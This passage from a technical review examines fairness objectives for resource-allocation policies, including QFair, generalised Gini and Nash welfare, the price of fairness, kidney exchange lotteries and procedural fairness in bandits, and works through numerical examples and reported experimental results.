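GIFF needs a separate set of values for each recipient, whereas QFair, proposed by Siddique, Li and colleagues, works with a single policy whose actions affect everyone. QFair leaves that policy unchanged but trains a new critic to judge how each action would affect welfare. To use it, the planner must have a fixed list of actions and be able to see the policy's action probabilities and each recipient's individual rewards.

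To train the critic, the planner first runs the existing policy with a few random actions mixed in. The program records each recipient's running total and how much each action raises the generalised Gini welfare of those totals. From these records, the critic learns to predict the further rise in welfare after an action if the existing policy then continues. During use, the system updates the running totals and changes the probabilities at every step:

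new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λ × critic's score)

A larger λ gives fairness more influence. Suppose the existing policy visits A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and the critic's scores are −1 for A and 1 for B. B's probability rises to 40% with λ = 0.5 and to 65% with λ = 1.

Siddique, Li and colleagues prove that a formula of this kind gives the largest estimated improvement for a limited change in the policy. But in practice they rescale the critic's scores at each step to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two actions, raw scores of 5 and 5.01 then have the same effect as 5 and 10. The system may therefore change its behaviour as much for a trivial gain in welfare as for a large one.

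The method also depends on how likely the existing policy is to take each action. An action with zero probability stays at zero. If the policy visits B only once in 1,000 weeks, λ must exceed about 3.5 before B becomes the more likely choice, even with scores of −1 and 1.

Siddique, Li and colleagues tested QFair on species conservation and two collection games, a maze of four rooms with three kinds of resource and a field with four crops that regrow at different rates. Each kind of resource or crop counts as a recipient. The table compares policies trained to maximise the total, the same policies with QFair, and policies trained for generalised Gini welfare from the start.

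| Policy | Total in the maze | Worst-off resource | Total in the field | Worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO with QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.03 |
| GGF-PPO | 280 | 57.05 | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C | 281 | 0.18 | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C with QFair | 269 | 0.33 | 695 | 0.02 |
| GGF-A2C | 257 | 2.79 | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 286 | 0.31 | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN with QFair | 287 | 0.25 | 639 | 0.22 |
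| GGF-DQN | 286 | 0.24 | 619 | 0.05 |

In the conservation problem, QFair gave the most balanced populations and the highest minimum. In both games, the worst-off recipient still got almost nothing, but welfare could rise because the recipients in the middle gained. With weights that halve at each rank, the average results in the field imply a welfare of about 47 for PPO, between 59 and 64 with QFair, and between 79 and 87 for GGF-PPO.

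One likely reason for the neglect is that the critic values each step as if the existing policy will take over afterwards. Collecting a distant crop takes several steps in the same direction, so the first appears to achieve little if the existing policy would then turn back. Retraining can fail too, since only GGF-PPO brought the worst-off recipient far above zero in both games.

QFair also raised the total in the field by between 15% and 21%. An increase of that size means the original policies were some way from maximising the total, so the test cannot show how much, if at all, QFair would lower the total in a well-trained system.

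### Whether a fair policy needs memory

Siddique, Li and colleagues argue that the best policy must take past rewards into account. But their stated goal is to maximise the welfare of expected total rewards, and Siddique and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that some optimal policy for this goal depends only on the current state.

Their argument rests on an example in which two recipients already have either (10, 2) or (2, 10), and the planner has one unit left to give. The unit should go to whoever has less, so the right choice depends on past allocations. Suppose both histories are equally likely and the weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

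| Rule for the last unit | Expected totals | Welfare of expected totals | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to whoever is behind | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.75 |
| Toss a coin | (6.5, 6.5) | 6.5 | 4.5 |

In this example, memory raises expected welfare, which is also what QFair's rewards add up to on average, but it does not change the welfare of expected totals. If (10, 2) were the only possible history, memory would be unnecessary under either objective because the planner would know from the start who would be behind.

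The two papers make different assumptions about time, but this does not explain the conflict. The 2020 result covers an endless process with discounted or average rewards, while QFair's theory covers a fixed number of rounds. A policy for a fixed number of rounds may need to know how many remain. For example, someone harvesting a fish stock might spare the breeding fish until the last round. But the policy needs only a clock for that, not a record of what each recipient has received.

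The 2020 result requires lotteries. QFair lets the system either draw an action at random or always take the most likely one. In the second case, memory can partly replace the lottery, for instance by letting the system alternate between Ann and Bob.

Siddique, Li and Cao make a similar case for memory when they add past rewards to the state. In their example, two recipients have already received 10 and 0 units, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller total and 0.2 on the larger, a program that scores only future rewards picks (5, 5), which scores 5 against 2. The final totals are then (15, 5), with a welfare of 7, while the other action leads to (10, 10), with a welfare of 10. The mistake comes from leaving past rewards out of the score. Because the earlier 10 units are certain, a planner that evaluates whole policies from the start picks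 the right action without memory. Their formal result is only that the best policy with memory does at least as well as the best without it, which is true because a policy can always ignore its memory.

In the QFair experiments, the critic learns to raise expected welfare, but the reported scores estimate the welfare of expected returns, because each recipient's returns are averaged over 100 test runs before the weights are applied. Expected welfare can't exceed the welfare of expected returns, so training the critic this way can still improve the reported scores.

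A planner who wants to maximise the welfare of expected totals could use a simpler critic. The planner would estimate each recipient's expected total under the existing policy, rank the recipients once, and train the critic on rewards weighted by those ranks. This critic needs no running totals, but the planner must update the weights if the adjusted policy changes the ranking. If the planner instead cares about the totals that recipients actually receive, QFair's running totals are useful, but the tests should calculate welfare for each run before averaging.

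## Testing an allocation policy and comparing objectives on data

Very different results can have the same welfare score. With weights of 3/4 on the worse-off district and 1/4 on the other, utilities of (1, 1) and (0, 4) both have a generalised Gini welfare of 1. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains a simulated running robot on the conflicting preferences of several "teachers", reports a generalised Gini score of 4,886 for its method and 3,313 for an older one. These scores show that welfare improved, but not whether the worst-off teacher gained or only the others did.

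### What to report

A planner should report the mean utility, the worst-off recipient's utility and the Gini index, along with the same figures for a utilitarian policy trained the same way. The mean shows how much benefit the programme produces. The worst-off recipient's utility shows whether the policy neglects anyone, and the Gini index also reflects inequality among everybody else. Comparing the two policies shows what the fairness objective changed. In the clinic example, where a visit yields 4 units in district A or 1 in district B, the figures are as follows.

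| Objective | Utilities of A and B | Mean | Worst off | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (4, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gini weights (3/4, 1/4) | (4, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nash | (2, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Maximin | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

A reader who saw only the index would choose maximin without learning that it cuts the mean by 60%. Pure waste may also leave the index unchanged. In Kumar and Yeoh's job test, each of four recipients gets 12.5 units under constant turn-taking and 24 under well-timed handovers, yet the index is 0 in both cases.

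Some papers instead use Jain's index, which is the square of the total utility divided by n times the sum of the squared utilities. It equals 1 when everyone has the same utility, so it is 1 for both results in the job test. *FairDICE* (2025) also reports the total utility and the sum of the logarithms of utilities, which would distinguish the two results.

The Gini index can be misleading for burdens because it can fall even when everyone is worse off. If one group has a 20% risk of becoming homeless again and another has a 40% risk, the Gini index of their risks is 0.17. Adding 20 percentage points to both risks lowers the index by 40%, to 0.10. In their homelessness test, Kumar and Yeoh guard against this by showing how far the index falls for each permitted increase in total risk.

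The planner can also publish the sorted list of utilities, or its percentiles if the population is large. Readers who disagree with the chosen rank weights can then calculate welfare with their own.

The utilitarian policy should have the same kind of network, the same data and the same amount of training as the fair one. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares ordinary and fair versions of the same algorithms in two simulated games, reporting both the number of apples eaten and the Gini index. In one game, the fair versions had a lower Gini index and seemed to eat slightly more apples. No policy can have a higher total than the utilitarian optimum, so if the difference is real, the ordinary versions had not reached that optimum, and the result does not show that a fair policy can match it.

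### Realised totals at several horizons

The index also depends on how long the planner waits before calculating it. Suppose that each week for a year, either Ann or Bob gets one unit. The table gives the average Gini index of the totals they actually receive.

| Plan | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss each week | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
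| One toss for the whole year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After one week the plans look equally unfair, because one person has the only unit. Longer horizons show whether bad luck evens out or lasts. If the planner averaged each person's total over many runs before computing the index, as in the QFair tests of Siddique, Li and colleagues, the index after a year would be about 0 for all three plans.

A learned policy also needs to be tested at the length of the real programme. Kumar and Yeoh's full-totals method, for example, succeeded over 500 rounds but not over 10,000.

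### When expected results look better than real ones

Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness of Sequential Resource Allocation Policies*, measured how far expected and realised results can differ. Their supplier, like the mobile food pantry, visits sites in a fixed order and learns each site's demand only on arrival. They generated 1,800 problems with 14 to 21 sites and simulated each one 250 times.

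They scored every policy in two ways. The first score is the lowest fill rate in each run, averaged over the runs, which is expected welfare under maximin. The second is the lowest of the sites' average fill rates over the runs, which is the welfare of expected fill rates. The table shows the results for 21 sites when supply was half or three quarters of expected demand.

| Policy | Average of the lowest fill rates | Lowest average fill rate |
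|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum for realised results | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Proportional to known and expected demand | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Optimum for the current and later sites only | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Planning two sites at a time | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fixed amount for each site | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The policy with the best expected results has by far the worst realised results. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Two sites share 2 units, and each needs 1 or 3 with equal probability. If each site always gets 1 unit, its fill rate is 100% or 33%, for an average of 67%. But the lower of the two fill rates is 33% unless both sites need only 1 unit, so it averages 50%. A supplier who knew both needs in advance could equalise the fill rates in every run. Each site's average would then fall from 67% to 58%, but the average of the lower fill rate would rise from 50% to 58%.

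Hojny and colleagues consider realised results more suitable for a single delivery round, and expected results more suitable for rounds that the supplier will repeat. Even when rounds repeat, a site that gets a fifth of its food this week may not be able to wait for a larger delivery.

The study also found that, under the policies that adapt to demand, a site's average fill rate depended heavily on its place in the route. The exact optimum for realised results often left the last site with a high fill rate, because the supplier had held food back for it. Fixed amounts produced much more equal fill rates across positions. A single average would hide these differences, so a food bank should report fill rates by position as well as overall.

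The number of sites matters too. Earlier tests of some of these policies used at most six sites. As the number rose from 14 to 21 with scarce supply, the realised score fell from 0.44 to 0.40 for planning two sites at a time and from 0.24 to 0.21 for fixed amounts, while those of the other policies in the table changed little. Both of the study's scores concern the worst-off site, so it does not compare generalised Gini with Nash welfare.

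### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of total utility that the planner gives up:

price of fairness = 1 − (total under the fair policy) / (highest possible total)

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) credits this measure to a 2011 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis. In the clinic, the highest possible total is 4 units a week. The Nash policy produces 2.5, so its price is 1 − 2.5/4 = 37.5%. Maximin produces 1.6, so its price is 60%. The price is 0 with Gini weights only because the planner still sends every visit to A. A report of the price should therefore include the worst-off recipient's gain, which is 0.5 units under Nash, 0.8 under maximin and 0 under Gini weights.

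The percentage loss in total utility also depends on how the planner measures utility. If the staff in A record each visit as 2 units instead of 4, the Nash schedule stays the same but its loss falls to 25%.

Other papers define the price of fairness as a ratio. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) divides the highest possible total by the highest total among fair allocations, which gives 1.6 for the Nash policy in the clinic. It then takes the largest such ratio over all possible problems. This maximum is a worst-case bound, so the loss in a particular programme may be much smaller.

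The same paper introduces a "strong" price, based on the fair allocation with the lowest total instead of the highest. The difference matters when several policies tie. With weights of 4/5 and 1/5 in the clinic, giving A any share of the visits from one fifth to all of them yields the same welfare. The ordinary price is 1 and the strong price is 2.5, so a planner who reports a price should also explain how they broke the tie.

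### Kidney exchange under several objectives

Chang and colleagues compare objectives on small kidney exchanges, where a pair's utility is its chance of a transplant. In the four-pair example described earlier, either the first and second pairs swap donors, or the second, third and fourth do. In a larger example with seven pairs, the planner can choose one three-way exchange, or two three-way exchanges that together cover every pair except the seventh.

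Their "Gini" objective is to minimise the index alone. The table adds results for maximising Gini welfare and for using weights that halve at each rank.

| Objective | Chance for the pair outside the larger option (4 pairs) | Expected transplants | Chance for the pair outside the larger option (7 pairs) | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 3 | 0% | 6 |
| Gini welfare | 0% | 3 | 0% | 6 |
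| Lowest Gini index | 50% | 2.5 | 0% | 6 |
| Nash | 33% | 2.67 | 20% | 5.4 |
| Halving weights | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Maximin and leximin | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 4.5 |

Maximising Nash welfare gives every pair a chance of a transplant, but it reduces the number of transplants by 11% in the smaller example and 10% in the larger. Maximising Gini welfare does not reduce the number of transplants, but it excludes one patient completely. With halving weights, maximising generalised Gini welfare leads to the same choice as maximin, and reduces the number of transplants by 17% in the smaller example and 25% in the larger.

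In the four-pair case, the planner's choice depends on the weights. Raising the chance of the three-way exchange by one percentage point takes a point from the first pair and gives one each to the third and fourth. Under Gini weights, the first pair's loss counts for 7/16 and the two gains together count for 8/16, so the planner always chooses the three-way exchange. Under halving weights, the loss counts for 8/15 and the gains for 6/15.

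If only two-way swaps are possible and the planner insists on the largest number of transplants, one lottery is best for leximin, Nash welfare and the Gini index, so data from such cases cannot help a planner choose between them. Chang and colleagues also prove that, with two- and three-way exchanges, any pair that can take part in an exchange can be included in a plan with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum.

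The experiments on real data used 25 groups, each with 200 pairs and 10 donors who had no partner in need. They compared the leximin lottery with a standard solver and with a version of that solver that shuffles its input. They did not test Nash or Gini objectives. Without reducing the number of transplants, leximin gave pairs that the standard solver almost never chose about a one-in-five chance of being chosen. With only two- and three-way exchanges, the largest plans covered 47 pairs on average. In about half of the groups, plans with at most one transplant fewer than the group's maximum were enough to give every eligible pair some chance.

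They also simulated 25 monthly rounds of two-way swaps, with unmatched pairs staying in the pool. Leximin cut the average wait from 3.71 months to 3.52, with practically the same number of transplants (1,243.4 against 1,243.5). Shuffling did almost as well, at 3.53 months. But these averages cover only patients who got a transplant, about a quarter of the 5,000 pairs in the simulation, and leave out those still waiting, who are the worst off.

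### Equal results and an equal say

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) object in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* that equal results do not give recipients an equal say in decisions. Suppose a clinic parks each day at one of two sites. Two villages are near the first site and one is near the second, and each gains 1 on a day when the clinic is near. With Gini weights, the clinic spends half its days at each site and every village averages 0.5, but the two villages near the first site together have no more influence than the one near the second.

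Under their rule, each of n recipients controls 1/n of the decisions and can spend that share only on their favourite options. The first site then gets two thirds of the days, which is also the Nash choice. A policy's procedural score is the fraction of these shares that it satisfies. Splitting the days equally scores 5/6, because it satisfies the single village's full third but gives the other villages only half of the days instead of the two thirds they control.

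Caiata and colleagues compared six objectives on 7,776 randomly generated problems with 2 to 10 recipients and 2 to 10 options. They also used 50 people's rankings of four options, assigning rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to first to fourth choices. Their generalised Gini weights halve at each rank.

| Objective | Share of best total, random problems | Procedural score | Share of best total, real rankings | Procedural score |
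|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 97% | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian | 100% | 0.78 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Nash | 100% | 0.82 | 99% | 0.76 |
| Generalised Gini | 98% | 0.87 | 80% | 0.74 |
| Maximin | 96% | 0.84 | 80% | 0.74 |
| Least inequality | 86% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.74 |

On the random problems, the price of fairness was about 2% for generalised Gini welfare and close to 0 for Nash welfare. On the real rankings, it was 20% and 1%, respectively. This large gap is little evidence of how milder rank weights would perform. With 50 recipients, weights that halve from each rank to the next put 97% of the total weight on the five worst off, which explains why the generalised Gini and maximin rows match.

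The generalised Gini policy had the lower total but an equality score of 1.00 on the real rankings, compared with 0.95 for Nash. This difference is larger than it looks because the score subtracts squared gaps in utility from 1. Two recipients with utilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would score 0.91, even if an equal result were possible.

Caiata and colleagues argue that a good second choice cannot make up for having no say. They imagine two children in a car, one who always gets the second-best seat and one who alternates between the best and the worst. Their average benefits may be similar, but only the child who alternates ever gets their favourite. They also cite the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who described a woman whose traffic case the court dismissed. She left angry because the judge had never heard her evidence.

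A welfare maximiser can answer with one of Caiata and colleagues' own examples. Village A gains 1 from a clinic day at the first site and 0.99 from a day at the second, while village B gains 0 and 1. Maximising either Nash welfare or Gini-weighted welfare means holding the clinic at the second site every day, which gives A 0.99 and B 1. Giving the villages an equal say splits the days evenly between the sites, which raises A's utility by 0.005 to 0.995 but halves B's to 0.5. People who did not know which village they would live in would expect a utility of 0.995 under the welfare maximiser's plan and about 0.75 under the equal split.

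Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself. The planner could instead count having a say as part of each person's utility, but would then trade it away whenever the other benefits were large enough, which they reject. The traffic case supports listening to people, but it does not show that people want to control a fixed share of decisions however much others lose. A planner can listen to recipients when choosing the utilities and the rank weights.

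When each recipient most wants to get the resource themselves, giving them an equal say means giving them equal turns. In the ARMMAN field trial, rotating the phone calls achieved much less than targeting them. The procedural objection is strongest against a planner who sets the utilities and weights without consulting anyone, because the recipients then have no influence.

### From simulations to real programmes

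Most of the utilities in these tests are assumed. Hojny and colleagues drew demands from a standard probability distribution. In the kidney lotteries, every transplant counts equally, however urgent the patient's need. The "real" rankings in the bandit test came from online workers who ordered pictures by the number of dots, so the rewards do not measure benefits to anyone.

Researchers also set the rank weights. *LEMUR* and Caiata and colleagues both halve the weight at each rank, and *LEMUR* leaves the choice of welfare function to future work. A planner can at least repeat a test with several sets of weights and report where the recommended policy changes. In the four-pair kidney example, Gini weights and halving weights lead to opposite answers about whether the first patient should have any chance of a transplant.

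Field trials would avoid the need to simulate how recipients respond. The ARMMAN trial measured real engagement, but its algorithm maximised the total. A trial comparing generalised Gini with Nash welfare could not assign individual mothers to different policies while they shared a budget and a ranking, because one mother's weight depends on how the others are doing. Each policy would need several separate groups of recipients, each with its own budget, because each group yields only one welfare score.
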